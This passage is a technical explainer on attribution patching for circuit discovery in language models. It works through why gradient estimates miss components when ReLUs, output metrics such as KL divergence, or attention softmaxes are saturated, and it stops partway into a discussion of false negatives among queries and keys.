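# Zero gradients and saturation in gradient-based attribution for mechanistic interpretability

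## How gradients stand in for causal tests on a model's components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the work on language models involves finding circuits, which are small sets of internal parts and connections that account for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The most direct way to learn whether a part matters is to change it and watch the output. Large models have too many parts to test each one this way, so researchers often estimate the effect of each change from a gradient, a set of slopes computed in a single backward pass through the network.

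The estimate takes little compute, but it can miss components that matter. If the output starts to respond only after a component has changed a good deal, the gradient at the starting point is close to zero, and so is the component's score.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Inside the model, each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is a running sum. Two kinds of component read from this sum and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and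 outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the total of what all earlier components wrote. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore describe the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, with the input embeddings at one end and the logits at the other. An edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it and represents one term in the receiving node's sum. A head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each earlier node has three edges to it. In GPT-2 Small, this gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, which add up to the 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues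 report. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the logits.

The task that recurs most in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it by hand through GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A sentence introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off where the recipient should come. Hanna and colleagues pair each such sentence with a version in which a third name replaces the repeated one:

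- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to"

The clean sentence calls for "Mary". The corrupted one gives no reason to prefer Mary to John. The metric, $M$, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and on Hanna and colleagues' thousand sentences it averages 3.80 for clean prompts and 0.03 for corrupted ones. (Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 on their own clean sample.)

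The choice of corruption limits what any later test can find. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar, and require a name as the next word. Parts of the model that deal only with those facts behave much the same on either prompt, so the comparison does not detect them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats this as the method's main advantage over deleting a component, but also as a source of error for anyone who forgets which facts the two prompts share.

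### Activation patching

The exact test is activation patching. For one edge it goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activation $a'$ that the edge carries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, where the edge would carry $a$. In the receiving node's sum, take out $a$ and put in $a'$. Every other node still reads the original value, and the rest of the run continues from there.
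3. Read off the metric and subtract its value in the unpatched clean run.

Write $M(a)$ for the metric when the edge carries $a$ and $M(a')$ for the metric after the swap. The exact effect is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

A strongly negative $\Delta$ means the clean run relied on what this edge carried. Some edges have a positive $\Delta$. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the correct name's logit, so corrupting their output raises the logit difference.

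Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each edge. One pair of IOI prompts takes 32,491 patched runs of GPT-2 Small, and a thousand pairs take more than 32 million. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left exact patching out of their GPT-2 Small comparisons because of the compute it required. Hanna and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small but not on two larger models, of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters. Patching smaller units, such as individual neurons, takes far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

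### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation from elementary calculus. Hold the rest of the clean run fixed and treat the metric as a function of one edge's activation. Near $a$, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so

$$M(a') \approx M(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a).$$

Here $\nabla M(a)$ is the gradient at the clean activation: for each number in the vector, it holds the rate at which the metric changes when that number alone moves. Subtracting $M(a)$ from both sides gives the score

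$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla M(a).$$

Suppose an edge carried only two numbers, $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 1.5)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient were $(0.4, -0.2)$. The difference is $(-2, 0.5)$, and the score is $-0.8 - 0.1 = -0.9$. The estimated effect of corrupting this edge is therefore a 0.9 drop in the logit difference.

Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the technique, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components are scored. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

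Nanda also sketched the version for edges, and Syed and colleagues turned it into a circuit-finding algorithm, edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge contributes one term to the receiving node's sum, so a small change on the edge changes the node's input by exactly the same amount. The slope for the edge is therefore the slope for that input:

$$\hat\Delta_{u\to v} = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\nabla_v M,$$

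where $u$ is the sending node, $v$ is the receiving input, and the gradient comes from the clean run. GPT-2 Small has 157 sending nodes and 445 receiving inputs. Their activation differences and gradients, multiplied together in the allowed pairs, supply all 32,491 scores. Hanna and colleagues write the same formula with a loss, $L = -M$, which flips the sign of every score and leaves its size alone.

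The linear approximation's accuracy depends partly on how far the patch moves the activation. In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimate tracked exact patching well for the outputs of single heads and for their queries, keys and values, but did badly for whole residual streams and for the first MLP. Patching a single edge makes a smaller change than either of those, so Nanda expected the approximation to hold better for edges. He also guessed that accuracy depends heavily on whether the patch moves some non-linear step of the network out of a saturated region, where its slope is near zero. An attention weight very close to zero or one is in such a region.

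### Which run receives the patch

The procedure above puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The reverse, denoising, puts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues, Syed and colleagues, and Hanna and colleagues all use noising. Nanda's original write-up mostly uses denoising, where the score is $(a - a')\cdot\nabla M(a')$, with the metric's gradient now taken on the corrupted run.

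Noising and denoising test different things, even with exact patches. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Suppose component C works if either A or B supplies the right signal. Noising A alone changes nothing because B still supplies the signal, whereas denoising A alone restores the output. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it.

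The patching direction also determines where the gradient is taken, and so whether flatness at the clean or the corrupted activation distorts the estimate. For example, suppose an activation is a single number, 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric is 3.8 when the number is above 4 and falls by 0.5 for each unit below 4, reaching 1.8 at 0. For simplicity, suppose also that the rest of the network responds in the same way in both runs. Noising, which moves the number from 10 to 0, has an exact effect of $-2$, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Denoising, which moves it from 0 to 10, has an exact effect of $+2$, but the gradient at 0 is 0.5, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.5 = 5$.

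When the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation, a noising estimate misses the component and a denoising estimate exaggerates its effect. The reverse happens when the gradient is close to zero at the corrupted activation. Nanda considers exaggeration tolerable because researchers will catch it if they check the highest scores with exact patches. Below, $a$ is the clean activation, $a'$ is the corrupted activation, and the gradient is taken at $a$ unless otherwise stated.

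### From scores to a circuit

To turn the 32,491 scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute value and keep the top $n$. The absolute value matters because a ranking by signed score would leave out heads like the ones that write against the correct name, which are also part of how the model does the task.

Selecting the top $n$ edges can leave a head with an outgoing edge but no incoming one. All of that head's input is then corrupted, so it can contribute nothing useful. Hanna and colleagues remove nodes that lack either incoming or outgoing edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain. With this pruning, wrongly omitting one edge can also remove the edges that depended on it. To lose fewer edges, they replace the top-$n$ rule with a greedy search that starts at the logits and at each step adds the highest-scoring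 edge leading into a node already in the circuit. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 Small.

Syed and colleagues checked the chosen edges against circuits that researchers had found by hand. Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered those circuits better than ACDC, an earlier automated search that relies on exact patches. However, matching a hand-found circuit is weak evidence that the edges are the right ones. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90 percent of the hand-found circuit's nodes, and it reproduced none of the model's behaviour.

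The measure they prefer is faithfulness. Run the model on the clean prompt, but let every edge outside the circuit carry its activation from the corrupted run. Nodes inside the circuit recompute their outputs from whatever mixture reaches them. Call the resulting metric $m$, and let $b$ and $b'$ be the full model's metric on the clean and the corrupted prompts. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

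With the IOI baselines above, $b = 3.80$ and $b' = 0.03$. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.05 has a faithfulness of $3.02/3.77$, or about 0.80. To reach 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for, it would need a logit difference of about 3.23. An empty circuit scores 0 and the complete model scores 1, but the score can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that omits the heads that reduce the logit difference might reach 4.50, which gives a score of 1.19. The normalisation makes it possible to compare tasks whose raw metrics have different ranges, but the score has weaknesses that can mislead a comparison between methods.

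The ranking of two methods may depend on the choice of $n$, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and summarises the curve in two ways. The area under the curve, where higher is better, rewards edges that help performance. The area between the curve and the line at 1, where zero is best, rewards circuits that match the full model, whether or not that means a higher metric.

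A faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once, but each edge's score reflects the effect of corrupting that edge alone. Because simultaneous corruptions can interact, even perfect scores would not guarantee a faithful circuit. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from both exact patching scores and gradient estimates, and they caution that even the exact scores are imperfect for this reason. An unfaithful circuit is therefore a sign that something went wrong, but not necessarily with the gradient.

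### What a score near zero can mean

An edge can land at the bottom of the ranking for reasons that have little to do with one another, and a standard identity helps to keep them apart. If the metric is smooth enough along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$M(a') - M(a) = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\,dt.$$

The exact effect is the activation difference times the average gradient along the line. Attribution patching uses the gradient at one end, $t = 0$, instead of the average.

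The function may be flat at that end but steep further along the line, which is the simplest form of the zero-gradient problem. In the one-number example, the gradient at 10 is zero, so the score is 0, although the average gradient over the whole line is 0.2 and the exact effect is $-2$.

One remedy is to average the gradients at several points along the path, as integrated gradients does. This can still fail if gradients are near zero along part of the path. In the example, the first six tenths of the line are flat. Sampling at 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 gives an average gradient of 0.2 and the correct answer. Sampling only at 10 and 5 gives a score of zero again, because both points fall on the flat stretch. The identity still holds, since the true average includes the flat stretch. Errors arise when a small sample has too many points there, or when the points lie on a path other than the one the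 patch follows.

The exact effect can also be small. In the IOI pair above, the two prompts are identical up to the word "John" or "Sally", and attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions. Every activation before that word is therefore the same in both runs, so $a' - a$ is zero and patching there has no effect, whatever the gradient is. Redundancy can also make the effect small. Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked out the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads that don't normally copy it began to do so. An exact patch on one of the original heads then understates what that head does in the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such backup is usually partial. In one study they cite, later components made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution.

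Activation patching can overlook a working head, which arguably makes it a poor test of importance, but a better gradient would not fix that. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the exact effect minus the estimate. Under this definition, a flat starting point and a badly sampled flat stretch both produce errors, but a small exact effect does not, because a score near zero is then correct. Nanda noticed that redundancy can also make the estimate too large. The backup response is strongly curved between the corrupted and clean activations, so the straight-line approximation may give a head a large score where the exact patch, after compensation, would show little effect.

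A zero score alone cannot distinguish these cases, but an exact patch on the edge would. Kramár and colleagues recommend this check for the components at the top of the ranking, where it exposes false positives and takes one forward pass per component. Components hidden by a flat gradient are further down, among thousands or billions of others, and finding them by exact patching would require the computation that the gradient was meant to avoid.

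## Two ways to get a zero gradient: a flat unit and a loss at its minimum

A backward pass finds an edge's gradient by multiplying the slopes along each route from the metric back to the edge, then adding the products. If a unit in the middle of the network has a slope of zero, the routes through it contribute nothing, but other routes can still contribute. If the metric itself has a slope of zero, no route contributes, and every edge in the model scores zero.

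### A flat unit

The smallest example of a flat unit uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output $f$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$. Beyond that, the ReLU outputs zero and $f$ stays at 1. The example compares the input $x = 2$ with a baseline of $x = 0$, a reference point that serves as the corrupted prompt. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the slope times the change in $x$ is also zero.

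A noising estimate of the patching effect misses a true effect of $-1$. A denoising estimate, taken at 0 where the slope is 1, is 2, which is double the true rise.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero as a violation of sensitivity, their requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. They studied a network's input features, such as pixels or words, but the arithmetic is the same for an activation inside the network.

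The problem was not new in 2017. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already warned that gradients mislead when the local slope is zero. Its successor, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrates saturation with two inputs instead of one. The network is equivalent to

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2),$$

so either input can bring the output to 1 without the other. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$ the ReLU is flat and both slopes are zero. Setting just one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other input keeps it at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both inputs go to 0.

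This two-input network is the OR gate from Heimersheim and Nanda's discussion of noising. Patching either input alone doesn't change the output, so the zero gradient correctly estimates the patch's effect, unlike in the one-input network. Shrikumar and colleagues still count the zero as a failure of both perturbation and gradients, because they want the scores to account for the output's whole rise above its reference value.

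DeepLIFT replaces slopes with ratios of finite changes. It runs the network on a reference input and on the actual input, and records every unit's activation in both runs. For a nonlinear unit with input $z$ and output $h$, the backward pass uses $\Delta h / \Delta z$, the change in output divided by the change in input, instead of the slope. In the two-input network with a reference of $(0, 0)$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore $1/2$, although the slope at the actual input is zero. Propagating this ratio back to the inputs gives each a score of $1/2$, and the two scores add up to the network output's rise of 1. In the one-input network the ratio is again $1/2$, $x$ changes by 2, and the score is 1.

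The same ratio corrects the opposite error. Take a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$, with a reference of 0. The output has risen by only 1, but the gradient score is 11 because the slope is 1 and $x$ has changed by 11. DeepLIFT's ratio is $1/11$, so its score is 1.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the ratios of finite changes it uses don't generally obey the chain rule. DeepLIFT can therefore give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, even though their gradients are always the same.

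### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the alternative that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses true gradients but takes them all along the way from the baseline to the input. Let $F$ be the function, $x'$ the baseline and $x$ the input, with features numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$. A point on the straight line between them is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

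$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the earlier identity, in which the total change equals the difference times the average gradient, but split into one term for each feature. That term is the feature's score:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

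The second equation is called completeness. It implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change in the output. The proof applies to ReLU networks despite their corners, since it requires only that $F$ be continuous and that its slopes exist almost everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) also show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the scores match those from a smooth approximation of the same network.

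For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 2, so the average slope is $1/2$. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in $f$ from 0 to 2, even though the gradient at 2 is zero.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite sample of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. We can check the approximation using completeness, which requires the score to equal the change in output. With only three points, at $x = 2/3$, $4/3$ and $2$, the slopes are 1, 0 and 0 and the score is $2/3$. The output rose by 1, which we can compute with two ordinary forward passes, so the sampling error is $1/3$.

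With several features, though, completeness determines only the sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input and so alone determines the output. Shapley-Shubik, another complete method, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each feature $1/2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

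Activation patching gives a different result from both, because setting either input to 0 takes the minimum from 1 to 0, an effect of $-1$. Integrated gradients therefore misses $x_2$ completely, as a plain gradient does, and more samples would not help because $x_2$ has no influence anywhere on the line. The average gradient is guaranteed to equal a patch's effect only if the path changes only what the patch changes. DeepLIFT's ratio rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input, which led Shrikumar and colleagues to add another rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

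Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Completeness doesn't depend on these uniqueness claims, because it holds for any smooth path between the two points. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method from input features to internal neurons.

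### A test on networks with known workings

Nobody knows in advance the right attribution scores for a trained network, so Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of an LSTM by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network, a type common in language processing before transformers. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, which gates protect or overwrite. Each gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

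One of Hao's networks detects whether a string contains more a's than b's. It adds a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. The gates must stay very close to 1, or the count leaks away. Hao varied a parameter $m$, which controls how deeply the gates saturate, to test its effect on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the output's score back through the layers in proportion to how much each unit contributed. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing as many a's as b's. Hao counted a heatmap, which shows the score of each symbol, as blank if LRP gave zeros to such a prefix.

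| $m$ | Gate value | Accuracy | Blank LRP heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 96.1% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

As the gates saturated, the network's accuracy improved and more of its heatmaps went blank. Accuracy had already reached 100 percent at $m = 7$, so saturating the gates further only produced more blank heatmaps.

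The blanks in the table are LRP scores near zero, not zero gradients. After equal numbers of a's and b's, the counter should be back at zero. Leaky gates leave a small residue that LRP can pass back, but saturated gates leave almost none. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input when every unit is piecewise linear, as a ReLU is. An LSTM's gates are curved, so its LRP scores can differ from gradient times input. The table is good evidence that saturation can erase an LRP score, but it doesn't measure how often a gradient would fail.

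Hao tested gradients more directly on another network, which detects any of the pairs ab, bc, cd and dc, even when other letters come between the two. Here the parameter $u$ controls how saturated the counter update is. On the string "accb", where only a and b matter, gradient times input gave zeros for all four letters at $u = 8$, but integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

Nonzero scores can still be wrong. The networks with $u$ set to 8, 16 and 64 classify strings identically and update their counters by amounts that differ by less than 0.001, yet integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for them. Integrated gradients did better in a deletion test at Hao's usual, much milder setting of $u = 0.7$. The test repeatedly removes the highest-scoring letter until none of the pairs is left, so a good method should require few removals. With integrated gradients,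 the test removed 47.5 percent of the string on average, compared with 65.7 percent with gradient times input and 96.1 percent with random scores. The best possible result was 42.7 percent.

On a network that predicts the next closing bracket, every gradient method, including integrated gradients, gave only zeros. Hao's explanation is that a unit is so saturated that its gradients vanish. Completeness implies that the exact integrals can't all be zero if the output differs from its baseline value. Most likely, the unit rises and flattens out within a tiny part of the line from baseline to input, and none of the sampled points fell there.

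These were older, hand-built networks, but the gap between the two gradient methods also appears in a large transformer. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) scored the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They then erased either the top-scoring tokens or all the others, and combined the resulting changes in the correct answer's probability into a single number, where higher is better.

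| Task | Random scores | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 |
| Reading comprehension | 1.75 | 29.15 | 61.61 |
| Film reviews | 1.49 | 1.69 | 11.12 |

On two of the three tasks, gradient times input barely beat random scores. Saturation may be only part of the reason. Jantsch and colleagues also mention shattering, in which gradients vary almost like noise between neighbouring inputs, and averaging should help with that too.

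### A loss at its minimum

A gradient can also vanish when no unit in the network is flat. The developers of ACDC, the automated search that relies on exact patches, recommended the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its metric. It measures how far the patched model's probabilities for the next token, $q$, have moved from the unpatched model's probabilities, $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

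The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It takes every token into account, so researchers don't need to decide which answers are right or wrong.

Syed and colleagues point out that this metric is useless for attribution patching. On the clean run, $q$ equals $p$, so the divergence is zero, the lowest value it can take. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so every edge scores zero, including those with large effects.

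To see what the gradient leaves out, suppose a patch changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i$. Each probability is then multiplied by $e^{\delta_i}$, and all of them are rescaled to add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}}.$$

Substituting this into the divergence gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j} - \sum_i p_i\delta_i.$$

For small changes, the logarithm expands to the average of the $\delta_i$, weighted by $p$, plus half their variance, plus smaller terms. The average cancels against the last sum, which leaves

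$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\delta_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

There is no first-order term. The leading term is quadratic, so doubling a small patch multiplies the divergence by about four.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives the more likely one a probability of 0.9. A patch lowers that token's logit by 1 and leaves the other token's logit unchanged.

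- The first-order estimate is 0.
- The second-order term is half the variance, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.045$.
- The exact value is $\log(0.9e^{-1} + 0.1) + 0.9 \approx 0.059$.

The patch lowers the token's probability from 0.90 to about 0.77, and a useful score should reflect that drop. If the metric were the difference between the two logits, the first-order estimate and the exact effect would both be $-1$.

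Unlike the ReLU beyond $x = 1$, the KL divergence is flat only at a single point. If the patch has lowered the logit by $s$ so far, the slope with respect to $s$ is $p - q$, the resulting fall in the token's probability. This slope is 0 at the start, about 0.055 halfway and about 0.132 at the end. A single gradient taken halfway would therefore give an estimate of 0.055, close to the exact 0.059. KL can thus still serve as the metric in EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the clean and the corrupted input. Second-order corrections, which add the curvature at the clean run, would give an estimate of 0.045.

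Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by running EAP with task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. They could still use KL with ACDC, since exact patching needs no gradient, and ACDC with KL recovered the circuit found by hand better than EAP did on one of the three tasks. KL is therefore a reasonable metric for exact patching, and the problem comes from taking its gradient at the clean run.

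Even with exact patches, KL divergence is positive whether a patch hurts or helps the correct answer. In the example, raising the likelier token's logit by 1, instead of lowering it, gives a divergence of about 0.035. A head that works against the right answer therefore looks the same as one that supports it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, list Hanna and colleagues among those who recommend KL, but leave it out of their own main results because it can become infinite. Every token should have a probability above zero, but a computer stores a small enough probability as exactly zero. If the patched model gives zero probability to a token to which the unpatched model gives a nonzero probability, the divergence is infinite. Wu and colleagues saw this in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and report that such zeros appear in both 32-bit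 and 64-bit arithmetic. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits should normally avoid the zeros, so this looks more like an implementation fault than a reason to reject KL. The KL experiments they completed led to the same conclusions as their other metrics.

### Metrics that saturate at the output

A metric can also flatten out without reaching a minimum. Suppose only two answers are possible and $d$ is the logit difference between them. The probability of the correct answer is the sigmoid of $d$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $p(1 - p)$. The slope peaks at 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely. At $d = 3.80$, the average for clean IOI prompts, it is about 0.021, and at $d = 10$ it is about 0.00005.

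The next table shows how much this matters for a patch that lowers the logit difference from its clean average of 3.80 to its corrupted average of 0.03. The calculation uses only the tokens for the two names, under the assumption that the logit difference changes linearly with the patch, so any error comes from the metric alone.

| Metric | Slope at the clean run | First-order estimate | Exact change |
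|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | −3.77 | −3.77 |
| Probability of the correct name | 0.021 | −0.081 | −0.471 |
| Log-probability of the correct name | 0.022 | −0.082 | −0.656 |
| KL from the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0.574 |

The estimate captures about a sixth of the true change when the metric is probability, and about an eighth when it is log-probability. Both metrics flatten when the probability is near 1, and the model is usually confident on a clean prompt. Log-probability is sometimes suggested as a fix because it stays steep when the probability is close to zero.

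On a single prompt, this shrinkage leaves the edges in the same order as the logit difference does, because the slope $p(1 - p)$ is a common factor in every edge's score. Averaging over many prompts can change the ranking. A prompt with $d = 10$ has about one five-thousandth of the weight of a prompt on which the model is undecided, so the prompts on which the model performs the task best have almost no effect on which edges enter the circuit. With KL at the clean run, the common factor is exactly zero, so every edge scores zero and the edges can't be ranked. A flat unit inside the network, by contrast, removes only the routes that pass through it, so it can push some edges below others on every prompt.

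Work on input features has mostly handled the same problem by explaining scores before they are converted to probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, defines the output to be explained in a classification task as the logit for one class. For circuits, the logit difference has the further advantage that its sign shows which answer a patch favours. But it doesn't change when a patch raises both names' logits equally or makes some third word the most likely answer.

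The logit difference is also less suited to tasks with many correct answers. In the subject–verb agreement task, any singular verb may follow "The book on the table". Adding up the logits of all singular verbs would give a very unlikely verb as much influence as a likely one. Wu and colleagues use the logit difference for IOI, where each answer is a single token. For subject–verb agreement, they use the difference in total probability between correct and incorrect answers. This metric lies between −1 and 1, so it flattens as it nears either limit. They compute the gradient at 200 points between the corrupted and the clean input, so the estimate can include points where the metric is not yet flat.

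## Saturated attention: queries and keys that gradients miss

Using the logit difference as the metric avoids the saturation that occurs with probabilities, but the softmax in every attention head can still saturate. When it does, the gradient can give a near-zero score to a query or key that controls which token the head attends to.

### The softmax inside a head

A head compares its query with each key by taking their dot product. After rescaling, these products are the attention scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and the softmax function turns them into the attention weights:

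$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

If there are only two keys, the first key's weight $p$ is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. The derivative of $p$ with respect to that difference is $p(1-p)$, as it was for the probability of an answer, so it is close to zero when the head attends almost entirely to one token.

Suppose the first score exceeds the second by 7 on the clean prompt, and patching the first key lowers the first score by 10.

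- The clean weight is 0.999 and the slope there is 0.00091.
- The linear estimate is $-10 \times 0.00091$, a fall of 0.009.
- In reality the gap becomes $-3$ and the weight drops to 0.047, a fall of 0.952.

If moving all of the attention from the second token to the first raises the logit difference by 4, the exact effect of the patch is $-3.8$, about as large as the whole difference between clean and corrupted IOI prompts. Attribution patching estimates $-0.04$, which is about 100 times too small.

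Patching in the other direction helps less here than it did for the ReLU, because a sigmoid is flat at both ends. Denoising the key in this example gives an estimated rise of 0.45, about half the true value. If the corrupted gap were $-7$ instead of $-3$, the weight would change by 0.998, but the estimate would be 0.013 in either direction.

With more than two keys, the gradient also depends on what the other tokens contribute. Let $g_j$ be the slope of the metric with respect to the weight $w_j$. By the chain rule,

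$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = w_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k w_k g_k\Big).$$

This is close to zero when $w_j$ is close to 0. It is also close to zero when $w_j$ is close to 1, because the weighted average in the brackets then nearly equals $g_j$. It can also be zero without saturation if all the tokens that receive attention contribute equally to the metric.

### How far a score has to move

When a patch changes only one key's score, by $\delta$, the new weight has a simple exact form, which *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, proves as a lemma:

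$$w' = \frac{w e^{\delta}}{1 + w(e^{\delta} - 1)}.$$

When a patch changes one key, the attention weights on all the other tokens shrink or grow by a common factor. Those tokens therefore behave like a single second key, and the two-key example applies no matter how many of them there are.

The formula also shows how a token that receives almost no attention can come to receive most of it. If its score rises by $\delta = \log(1/w)$, its weight becomes $w' = 1/(2 - w)$, which is just over one half. For a weight of 0.001, that rise is 6.9, and the linear estimate of the new weight is 0.008. A rise of 4 takes the weight only to 0.05 (linear estimate 0.005), and a rise of 9 takes it to 0.89 (linear estimate 0.010).

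Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a version of this for a small attention weight $w$. The weight stays at or below about 0.05 if the score rises by at most $\log(1/w) - 3$, and reaches 0.95 or more if the score rises by at least $\log(1/w) + 3$. The result assumes that the other scores stay fixed and that the score responds linearly to the patched state. They use it to explain how patching along a learned direction can draw attention to a token that patching the full state leaves unattended. For attribution patching, the gradient at a small weight is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a patch is large enough to cross the threshold near $\log(1/w)$.

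### False negatives among queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues found this failure by ranking components by the exact effect of patching each one, then comparing that with a ranking by attribution score. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head, at each token position, as a separate component. A false negative is a component that ranks near the top by exact effect but far down by attribution score.

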